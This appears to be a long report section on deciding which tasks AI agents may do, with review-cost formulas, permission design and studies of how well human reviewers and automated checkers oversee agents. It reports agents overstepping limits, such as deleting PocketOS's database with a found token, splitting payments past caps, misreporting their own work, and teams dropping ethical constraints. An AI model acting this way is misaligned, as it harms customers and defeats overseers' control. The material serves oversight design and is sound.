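| Exploratory | High | Low | AI produces options, and people choose and revise | Ideas for campaigns |
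| Strategic | High | High | Executives define the problem and judge the results, and AI supports the analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

One NZ's leaders began with one rule, that the company could never get a price wrong for a customer, and used it to decide which customer service interactions an AI agent could handle and which needed a person. Agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app. One NZ tries new agents on small groups of customers first, and each agent has a named owner in the business who answers for its results. For an agent that reconciles accounts, the owner was the chief financial officer.

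The price rule is useful because staff can check whether a price matches the price list, whereas "give good service" would leave each of them to decide where the boundary lies. Taken literally, the rule also prohibits letting a language model state a price from memory, because it allows fewer errors than the model would realistically make.

However, the matrix has no dimension for how easily someone can check a decision, and two consequential decisions can differ greatly in that respect. The evidence for the matrix is also thin, because executives described their own programmes and MIT CISR doesn't compare One NZ with firms that sorted decisions differently.

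Decisions also move between the boxes of the matrix. One NZ's marketing teams first asked agents for content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. MIT CISR describes this as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions. In managing its network, the company has gradually let agents act on more of their own analysis, although the matrix puts people in charge of those decisions.

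### When a review is worth its cost

For decisions with a right answer, a firm can estimate whether an approval step is worth having. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion combines how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the value of correct and incorrect decisions, and how likely a failure is. A simpler version works for reviews of an AI's decisions.

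Suppose the AI is wrong in a share p of cases, and an uncaught error costs L. Without review, the expected loss per case is p·L. A reviewer costs c per case and has a catch rate of d, which means that she detects that share of the errors. If she corrects every error she detects, the expected cost with review is p·(1 − d)·L + c. Review is therefore worthwhile when

p·d·L > c.

At the retailer's American branch, the agent is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. A review takes a clerk four minutes, which costs $2 at $30 an hour. If L is the loss from an error, 0.01 × 0.8 × L has to exceed $2, so a refund is worth reviewing only if an error would cost more than $250. The loss can be much larger than the refund. Wrongly refusing a $40 refund for a kettle could cost the retailer a customer who would have spent $300.

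Most of the properties Tomašev and colleagues list correspond to terms in this formula. Criticality and irreversibility raise L, uncertainty usually raises p, and easy checking lowers c and raises d. Subjectivity has no corresponding term, because an error rate only makes sense if there is a right answer.

Reviewers also overturn decisions that were correct. If they do this in a share f of the correct cases, and each such mistake costs K, the condition becomes

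p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·K.

If f is 2% and K is $50, the threshold rises from $250 to about $374. In 10,000 requests, the agent makes 100 errors. Reviewers catch 80 of them but also overturn 198 correct decisions. When an AI is rarely wrong, even careful reviewers can do more harm than good, because most of the decisions they review are correct and they overturn some of these by mistake.

Higher stakes don't necessarily make review worthwhile. Suppose wrongly overturning a decision costs as much as missing an error (K = L). At these rates, review then makes things worse at any value of L, and even a reviewer who cost nothing would have to overturn fewer than about 0.8% of correct decisions to be useful. A firm that sends its highest-stakes cases to a person needs to know how often that person is wrong.

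The test can also approve a nearly useless review. At nine seconds per request, the clerk's time costs 7.5 cents. If she catches just 5% of errors and overturns no correct decisions, review pays whenever an error costs more than $150, which looks better than the $250 threshold for a four-minute review. But for an error that costs $900, the quick review gains about 38 cents per case and the slow one gains $5.20. The firm should compare the gains, p·d·L − c, rather than stop at the first kind of review that passes. It also needs to measure the catch rate, because the 80% used here is an assumption.

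### What the formula leaves out

L depends on whose losses the firm counts. When a public body wrongly refuses a benefit, most of the loss falls on the claimant, so an agency that counts only its own costs will review too little. Counting the claimant's loss helps but doesn't fully account for rights, because a person entitled to a hearing keeps that right even when the hearing costs more than the errors it would prevent.

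Expected losses are a sensible guide for a firm that makes the same small bet thousands of times, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. They are a much worse guide when one error could bankrupt the firm or kill someone, because later successes can't make up for it. Such errors are also rare, which makes their probability hard to estimate.

The formula treats each case separately, but an AI often makes the same mistake many times. Suppose the American agent is always right, except that about one week in a hundred an update makes it misread the returns policy and get all 10,000 requests wrong. Its average error rate is still 1%. If each error costs $40, no request is worth reviewing under the formula, because 0.01 × 0.8 × $40 is only 32 cents. Yet the bad week costs $400,000. Checking 20 requests every Monday would cost $40 a week, or $4,000 over a hundred weeks, and would almost certainly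 reveal the problem on the first day, unless the reviewers misread the policy in the same way. So a firm should sample decisions even when each error costs little. Tomašev and colleagues warn of the same danger on a larger scale, where many organisations depend on a few underlying models and those models fail together.

An accurate decision can still be illegitimate if whoever made it had no right to decide. An employee may accept dismissal by a manager who has heard her side and has to answer for the decision, but object to an equally accurate dismissal by software. Adding a person who only signs the letter and takes on the liability, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", doesn't make the dismissal legitimate.

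Reviewing and deciding also give people practice. If the clerks stop handling claims, their catch rate may fall, and the retailer will notice only when it needs them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI would otherwise do, to maintain their skills. The benefit comes in later cases, so this looks wasteful on a single refund.

### What people want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would hand to an AI agent that could do them completely. The survey had 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person rated one scenario per area on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it).

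Desired automation averaged 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, compared with 1.96 for workplace and professional tasks and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People wanted to hand over the whole task in 15% of the ratings and none of it in 16%. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor that Wheeler and colleagues found. After adjustment for the other factors, each extra point of trust was associated with about half a point more desired automation. People who worried that life would become less fulfilling tended to want less automation. Concern about privacy varied between areas but didn't independently predict how much people would delegate.

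Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and people stay involved, oversee it or have the final say. Their figures only partly support this. Of 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do the task, 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked it to carry out the task, and 26% asked for both. Only 9% explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for the person. Many people may have taken their final say for granted, but a firm can't cite these answers as evidence that people want to approve everything.

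The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI, and they judged hypothetical agents whose mistakes had never harmed them. They rated tasks they themselves would delegate, so their ratings are weak evidence of what a customer wants when a retailer's agent refuses her refund.

Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary. The workers may have been protecting their jobs, but technical necessity is also a narrow standard, because a task can be worth keeping even when AI can do it.

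Scientists give some of those reasons in Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. Ai2, a research institute that builds AI tools for science, interviewed 17 researchers from the natural, applied and social sciences. Many were happy to have AI handle large datasets, coding, the documentation of procedures and administrative work. They wanted to be able to check an agent's methods and sources, and to know who would take responsibility for the findings. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing from producing it.

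A sample of 17 people from Ai2's network can't show how common these views are, but other small studies found similar ones. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 scientists about physical work in the lab and the field. Some, such as neuroscientists who implant sensors in rodents' brains, thought the stakes were too high to risk an AI's errors. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), scientists were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. This suggests that the decisions people want to keep depend partly on how the agent is built, which a firm can change.

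### Who may move the boundary

As models improve, their error rate p falls and fewer decisions pass the review test. If the American agent's error rate dropped from 1% to 0.1%, the threshold would rise from $250 to $2,500. Somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough to raise the threshold.

The agent shouldn't decide what it is allowed to do. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. A clerk with a long queue is also badly placed to decide, because every loosening of the limits makes her work easier. It makes more sense to give the decision to the person who is accountable for the losses, and to have someone else collect the evidence. MIT CISR recommends a human risk owner for consequential decisions, with clear authority to change the system. Tightening the limits can be easier than loosening them,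 with any clerk free to stop the agent but only the owner able to extend what it may do.

Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority. An agent with little record of good work faces spending caps and mandatory oversight, and it earns more freedom as its reputation improves. They point out that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, so a clean record with $20 phone cases is weak evidence that it can be trusted with $900 laptops.

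A convincing record also requires many cases. Suppose the owner wants to be fairly sure that an agent's error rate is below 0.1%, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. They would have to review about 3,750 requests without finding an error, because an agent with an error rate of 0.1% would pass this test only 5% of the time. At $2 per review, the test would cost $7,500. It is practical for the branch, which receives that many requests in a few days.

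An organisation may have to decide repeatedly which decisions AI may take. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it, though minor updates might go through faster. Even a firm that never applies for a certificate could reconsider what an agent may decide whenever the supplier updates it.

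Some decisions are too rare for this method. A company that dismisses 40 people a year would need more than ninety years to collect 3,750 cases, and it would replace the model many times before then. Tests on past or invented cases can help, but they can't fully reproduce a real dismissal. This is one good reason to reserve certain decisions for people, however capable the model appears.

Another argument for fixed rules is that they withstand pressure. A manager who reconsiders the boundary every quarter will hear each time that competitors are faster. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to reward agents that skip expensive safety checks. For some kinds of task, such as financial transactions and the handling of health data, they want mandatory checks that nobody can bypass for efficiency.

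The main argument against fixed rules is that they can harm the people they are supposed to protect. If an AI detects a disease more reliably than doctors, a rule that only doctors may decide leads to missed diagnoses. Feng and colleagues observe that when information is too complex for the user to understand, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Tomašev and colleagues argue that oversight should change with the task, drawing on contingency theory, the view in organisational research that no single structure is best everywhere.

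A rule that only a person may make a decision also achieves little if the agent still prepares everything the person signs. The rule has to specify which parts of the work the person does. It could, for example, require a manager to hear from the employee before seeing any recommendation.

Fixed rules are easiest to defend when people would object to AI making the decision even if it never made a mistake. Examples include deciding how generous the retailer should be to its customers and who may change the agent's limits. Rules based on today's error rates should be reviewed as the agent improves. If only people may refuse laptop claims because the agent misreads photographs, the retailer should drop the rule once the agent reads them well. Writing the reason next to each rule would show later managers which rules new evidence can overturn.

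## Turning a boundary into permissions, limits and escalation rules

Suppose the retailer's American branch decides, based on the cost of review, that the agent may refund up to $250 and a person decides anything larger. If this rule is only written in the agent's instructions, it can't block a payment. When the agent's login to the payment system also allows a $900 refund, the agent can issue one, and whether it does depends on how it interprets its instructions.

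### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes an incident on 24 April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

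Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database that PocketOS's customers relied on, along with the volume's backups. The next morning, people arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

One of the agent's written rules prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't cover it, though any engineer would have understood the intention. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had violated its rules. That is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible confession on request. The evidence that the token allowed the deletion is much stronger, since both companies agree that it did.

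Crane and Railway disagree about how the token came to be so powerful. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project, but concedes that customers could easily miss them. A narrower token might have protected the production database, depending on how PocketOS had arranged its projects.

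Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but a command sent by software took effect immediately. Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway has also extended the delay to commands sent by software. Crane rightly concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", although he had a motive to blame his suppliers, and his own company had left the token unsecured.

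### The $250 rule in operation

Somebody has to own the rule at the refund desk. In *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), James Cook of IBM discusses an agent that explains parental leave, works out whether an employee qualifies and starts the request. If it makes a mistake, the fault could belong to HR, IT, compliance or whoever runs the process. Naming an owner prevents each department from assuming that another is watching the agent, but it achieves little if the owner can't change the agent's settings, or if she leaves and nobody replaces her.

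The agent also needs its own account. If it used a clerk's login, it would have all her permissions, and the records would attribute its payments to her. But its own account can still be too powerful. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes how restrictions get lost between systems. A policy that allows sending one particular summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail, and then a check that the credential is valid, so no system verifies the recipient. In the same way, a rule allowing refunds of up to $250 to the card that paid could become a general permission to issue refunds, and then a check that the login is valid.

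Some systems check even less. Wei and Xiong cite a measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents through MCP, a common standard for such connections. About 41% exposed tools without any authentication. For sensitive systems, Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving an agent permissions only when a task requires them and having them expire when the task ends. An access token left in a file would then usually no longer work.

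The spending cap belongs in a payment gateway, a separate program that every refund has to pass through. If the cap is $250, the gateway would reject a $251 refund even if a customer's message had tricked the agent into approving it. The cap fails if the agent can give away value in another way, such as by sending a $900 replacement laptop instead of a refund.

Some conditions for escalation are easy for software to check, such as a claim above $250, a customer's third claim in a month or a second failed payment. "Escalate when unsure" is less dependable, because an agent that is confidently wrong won't escalate. Too many escalations can also overload the clerks who review them. If a fifth of the 10,000 weekly requests are escalated and each takes four minutes to review, the clerks need 133 hours a week. A branch that had planned for a twentieth would have staffed only 33 hours, and its clerks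 would soon be approving claims in seconds.

A log lets the owner find the affected customers after something goes wrong. The gateway should record the payments itself, since an agent's own account of its work may be wrong. The log also has to include refusals, the evidence the agent opened and the version of the model it ran on. Otherwise the owner can't tell who should have received a refund.

Any clerk should be able to pause the agent. Pausing prevents further payments but can't recall money that has already reached a customer's bank, so a short delay before payments go out makes pausing more useful. A pause can also take time to work. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, warns that withdrawing permission from a disconnected task may not take effect at once. It recommends short-lived permissions for risky work and a stated limit on how long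 withdrawing permission can take.

When the agent is paused, staff have to take over its work. At four minutes per request, the agent's weekly workload would take clerks 667 hours, which is full-time work for about 17 people. A branch with five clerks will hesitate to pause the agent, even if the pause button works well. A hand-back procedure should therefore set out which claims come first and which customers will have to wait. The clerks also need to know what the agent has promised each customer and which payments are still pending, or they may pay twice. The procedure fails if nobody has rehearsed it, or if the clerks no longer have access to the systems they need.

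### Two documents for delegating work

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) observe that firms often bury such decisions in prompts and software settings. They propose recording the decisions in two documents.

The Agency Justification Record asks whether the task needs an agent at all. A good candidate meets most of six criteria:

- Nobody can fix the steps in advance.
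- The material is unstructured, such as letters or photographs.
- The work requires actions in several systems.
- People can see whether it is going well before harm occurs.
- The team can limit the harm.
- The agent should beat the existing method by a margin that the team sets beforehand.

Arora and colleagues apply the criteria to two invented cases. An agent that coordinates hospital discharges meets all six and has to reduce delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. An agent that comments on programmers' code fails four, and a language model with a fixed prompt would be enough for that task. It fails them because the steps are predictable, the material is structured, the agent only reads from one system and the expected gain is small.

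Some conditions rule out an agent however many criteria it meets, for example if a fixed procedure already works or if actions are "irreversible or high-stakes". Read literally, the second condition would exclude the hospital agent. Arora and colleagues accept that agent because a clinician has to sign the discharge, so the condition apparently applies to what the agent may do alone rather than to the whole task.

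The refund desk passes only in part. If the courier has recorded the damage and the item cost $15, a simple rule can pay the refund without an agent. The case for an agent is stronger when a customer sends photographs and a letter from a repair shop.

If the team goes ahead, it writes an Agentic Delegation Policy, which covers purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance, and evolution. Authority has three tiers. The agent may carry out autonomous actions without review, may only propose advisory actions until a person approves them, and may never take prohibited actions, whatever anyone instructs. The purpose part includes when to stop, because whether an agent should keep trying is a decision that somebody ought to make. A short policy for the refund desk could look like this:

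| Part | Rule | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle claims for faulty or damaged goods within two days. Stop after three failed attempts, or when the customer asks for a person | The case system counts attempts and days. Staff test whether the agent recognises requests for a person |
| Authority: autonomous | Read orders and claims. Refund up to $250 per order and $500 per customer a month, to the original card | The gateway adds up all refunds before paying |
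| Authority: advisory | Propose a decision on any claim above $250 | The gateway and case system wait for a clerk |
| Authority: prohibited | Change its own limits, issue vouchers or send replacements | The agent's account has no such permissions |
| Information and memory | Follow the returns policy over anything a customer writes. Keep photographs only until the case closes | Deletion is automatic. The priority of the policy is only an instruction, so staff test it |
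| Coordination | Give the clerk the evidence, any promises and any pending payments | The case system rejects an incomplete handover |
| Assurance | Log every payment and refusal. Check 20 decisions each Monday | The head of operations answers for the checks |
| Evolution | After every update, repeat the tests for each limit and escalation condition | The account stays off until the agent passes |

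The last column is an addition to Arora and colleagues' template. It shows which rules rely on the agent to comply. Arora and colleagues developed the template with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on a real system, so nobody knows whether firms that use the template have fewer failures.

### When one agent assigns work to another

The refund agent might pass photographs to a second agent and payments to a third. Such a delegation chain needs a rule that a delegate may never hold more authority than its delegator. Tomašev and colleagues would go further, giving each agent only the authority its part of the task requires. The agent that examines photographs then can't pay anyone, even if a picture contains hidden instructions to do so.

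Requirements for human approval must also still apply when one agent delegates work to another. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a system of digitally signed permissions for agents, in which an action that needs a person's confirmation still needs it after being delegated. *AESP* (2026) proposes a payment protocol that sends every request for review to the human, so an agent can't approve requests from the agents beneath it.

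Agents can get around a limit on each action by splitting a large action into smaller ones. Suppose an agent can refund up to $250 without a person's approval, and a customer claims $900 for a laptop. The agent assigns the claim to four others, which pay $250, $250, $250 and $150. None has more authority than the first agent, and every payment is within the limit, but together they have paid $900 without that approval. This can happen without any agent intending it, because an agent trying to settle claims may find that a $900 refund fails and smaller ones succeed. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents, warns that sequences of valid payments can break the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing.

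The limit should therefore apply to the order, and every agent's payments should count against it. Two agents working at the same time can still exceed the limit if both see that $250 remains and pay, so the gateway has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step before either payment goes out.

A lost message can also cause overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example that translates easily to refunds. Two agents share a budget of $500 and receive $250 each. Agent B spends its share. Agent A sends a payment of $250, but the confirmation never arrives. After a while, the controlling software treats A as failed and returns its $250 to the budget, and B spends that as well. Then A's original payment goes through, bringing total spending to $750.

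Zhu and Wang would keep A's $250 reserved until there is proof of what happened to the payment. This can leave money idle, and if the proof never comes, the firm has to treat that part of the budget as spent. They proved that the method keeps spending within the budget under stated assumptions, including a gateway that no payment can bypass. They also checked it in simulations with crashes and repeated messages, but have not tried it in a working business. They cite earlier work that documents 63 budget overruns in live systems, so the problem does occur in practice.

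### Teams of agents that ignore their own objectors

Limits on authority don't ensure that the aims behind a task are preserved when the task is divided. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, compared teams of agents with single agents running the same model on 12 tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy advised a business in scenarios based on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

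The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. A language model graded the consultancy proposals for business value and for adherence to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The researchers measured the software results directly, using figures such as the share of sepsis cases missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents, on average. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically.

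Refusals explain only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. A single agent that refuses gets a perfect score, and excluding refusals reduces the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original scale from 1 to 7. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, at 0.38 against 0.72.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. When managing agents split the work into parts, ethical constraints that they didn't write into a part tended to disappear. An agent assigned financial projections, for example, prepared them without applying those constraints. When agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues didn't answer and left them out of later emails. On the software team, reviewing agents often approved work after running only the existing tests. One reviewer had written a more balanced news algorithm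 but still approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

The gap depends heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two GPT models they tested, one of which scored low on ethics even as a single agent. These models date from 2025, and their successors may behave better or worse. A firm that has tested each of its agents separately should still test the team. It should also repeat constraints in every part of the work, so that the refund agent that writes refusals is also told not to refuse valid claims to save money.

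### Failures that limits prevent, and failures they don't

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled delegated work in a way its user didn't expect. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories.

Enforced limits would help most when an agent exceeds its authority or wastes resources. In 15.4% of the failures, the agent kept running without making progress, which a limit on time or spending would end. In another 9.1%, it used far more resources than the task warranted. Agents did work outside the task in 7.5%, took consequential steps without asking in 4.2%, and created unnecessary sub-agents or gave them too much power in 0.6%. These categories make up about 37% of the failures, but limits would prevent only some of those. For example, an agent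 with permission to edit a document can still rewrite a paragraph that its user only wanted comments on.

Vague instructions probably explain part of that 7.5%, and part of the 1.8% of failures in which an agent made plans the user never wanted. If the branch tells its agent to "keep customers happy", giving generous refunds is a reasonable way to follow that instruction. The categories describe what the agent did, not how clear the user's instructions were, so we can't tell from them how many failures better wording would have prevented.

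Clear wording often isn't enough. In 13.0% of the failures, the agent violated an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. In a further 10.3% it misreported its own actions, for example by claiming to have updated a file it hadn't touched. A log that the agent can't write to can reveal a false report, which a spending limit doesn't prevent.

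The percentages describe complaints in online communities that are mostly about coding, and they are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, the resulting ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit. For failures of authority, these users tended to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Across all failures, their most common remedy was rewriting the instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term changes they described.

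The users also judged the most serious failures, including acting without permission and bypassing security controls, to be the hardest to notice. A clerk at the refund desk may therefore never notice that an agent has started splitting payments, but a gateway that adds up the refunds on each order will block a second refund that takes the total past $250.

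## What human reviewers catch, and how to test them

The $250 threshold for reviewing refunds was based on the assumption that clerks catch 80% of the agent's errors. When researchers plant errors and count how many of them people catch, the rate is usually much lower.

Doubts about human review predate AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He argued that agencies should have evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. Working together tended to help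 when people alone were better than the AI alone.

### Why reviewers stop noticing errors

People easily miss rare errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those cells on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. People who rarely see a positive case become more inclined to answer "negative", which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The refund agent is wrong in only 1% of cases, so its reviewers have even more reason to expect the next proposal to be fine.

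Repetition probably makes this worse. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving the same kind of request many times. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, which ask permission before actions such as running a command or reading a file. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

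Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The data are self-reported and can't show cause and effect. Still, given these results, a firm has little reason to expect much from a training course that only warns clerks about automation bias.

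Reviewers are also short of time. In the same survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce. The refund manager with nine seconds per request has the same problem.

Reviewers usually see the AI's answer first, which affects what they look for afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this anchoring, along with automation bias, among the causes of weak oversight. One remedy it proposes is to have people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation.

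Wrong answers can be convincing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes returned code with hidden defects. The code passed the automatic checks, but the instructions had warned that these covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the second round.

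In 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A clerk who says she is sure about a refund may also be wrong. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Visible failures made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. With so few cases, the size of the drop is very uncertain, but a firm shouldn't count on last month's mistake to keep its clerks alert.

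Low catch rates also occur outside software. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* directly compared people who approve an agent's actions with an automated checker that does the same job, and set out the evidence for switching to the checker. Until then, Claude Code had by default asked users before it ran commands or changed files. In "auto mode", a separate AI model examines the proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

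A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the checker's on the same commands.

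| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the checker caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands the checker missed, although people often justify having a human reviewer as a way to catch what the machine misses.

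Testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline is a difference between people who saw it early and others who saw it late. It is still the pattern we would expect from approval fatigue.

A catch rate of 13.6% makes review at the refund desk much harder to justify. If the agent is wrong in 1% of cases and each review costs $2, review pays when 0.01 × 0.136 × L exceeds $2, where L is the loss from a mistake. The break-even loss rises from $250 to about $1,470, so even a mistake that costs the full price of a $900 laptop would no longer justify the review. Reviewers would catch about 14 of the 100 errors in 10,000 requests.

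This is only an illustration, because someone who clicks through prompts doesn't spend four minutes on each. A nine-second review would break even if each error caused a loss of about $55, but 86 of the 100 errors would still get through.

### Reviewing plans, and knowing when to interrupt

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. One explanation is that plans are easier to judge. A clerk may see nothing wrong with the fortieth payment of the morning, but would probably object to a plan that says "refund everyone who bought this kettle, without asking for photographs". Users also review a plan once, instead of answering dozens of separate prompts.

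The survey of developers fits this explanation. When Wu and colleagues asked why people step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A good plan would reveal many misunderstandings before the agent has done anything.

But a rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. Plans involve taste more than single commands do, so users may reject a safe plan because they'd rather do the work another way. Nobody planted errors in the plans, so we can't tell from the 39% how many bad plans users approved.

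An agent can also depart from its plan. At PocketOS, a plan written at the start would almost certainly not have mentioned deleting a storage volume. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about the shortcuts they use when overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Plan review makes sense for checking the agent's aim and approach, as long as something else, such as the payment gateway, limits what the agent can do afterwards.

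People can also oversee an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people use Claude Code as they gain experience. About 20% of new users' sessions ran with every action approved automatically, rising to over 40% for experienced users. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

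Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when needed. Part of the rise is probably mechanical, since a user who approves every action can stop Claude by saying no and has less need to interrupt. Not every interruption is oversight, either. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the reasons people gave: 32% were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

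The two studies are compatible. The testers in August answered prompts from the software, whereas the experienced users in February could choose when to look. These users may be very good at spotting trouble, but the February study included no planted errors, so it can't show how much they missed. To find out, a researcher would have to plant dangerous actions in the sessions of people who monitor an agent this way.

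### Handing routine approvals to a checker

The argument for replacing routine approvals with an automated check is that people were barely checking anyway. An automated checker doesn't tire after 50 prompts, and it lets the agent work longer unattended. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its Claude Code plans from 14 August. OpenAI had already released a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses a separate agent to approve or deny actions that cross a set boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often. Cursor's coding tool now has its own checker too. Gomes and McPeak at Cursor report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption.

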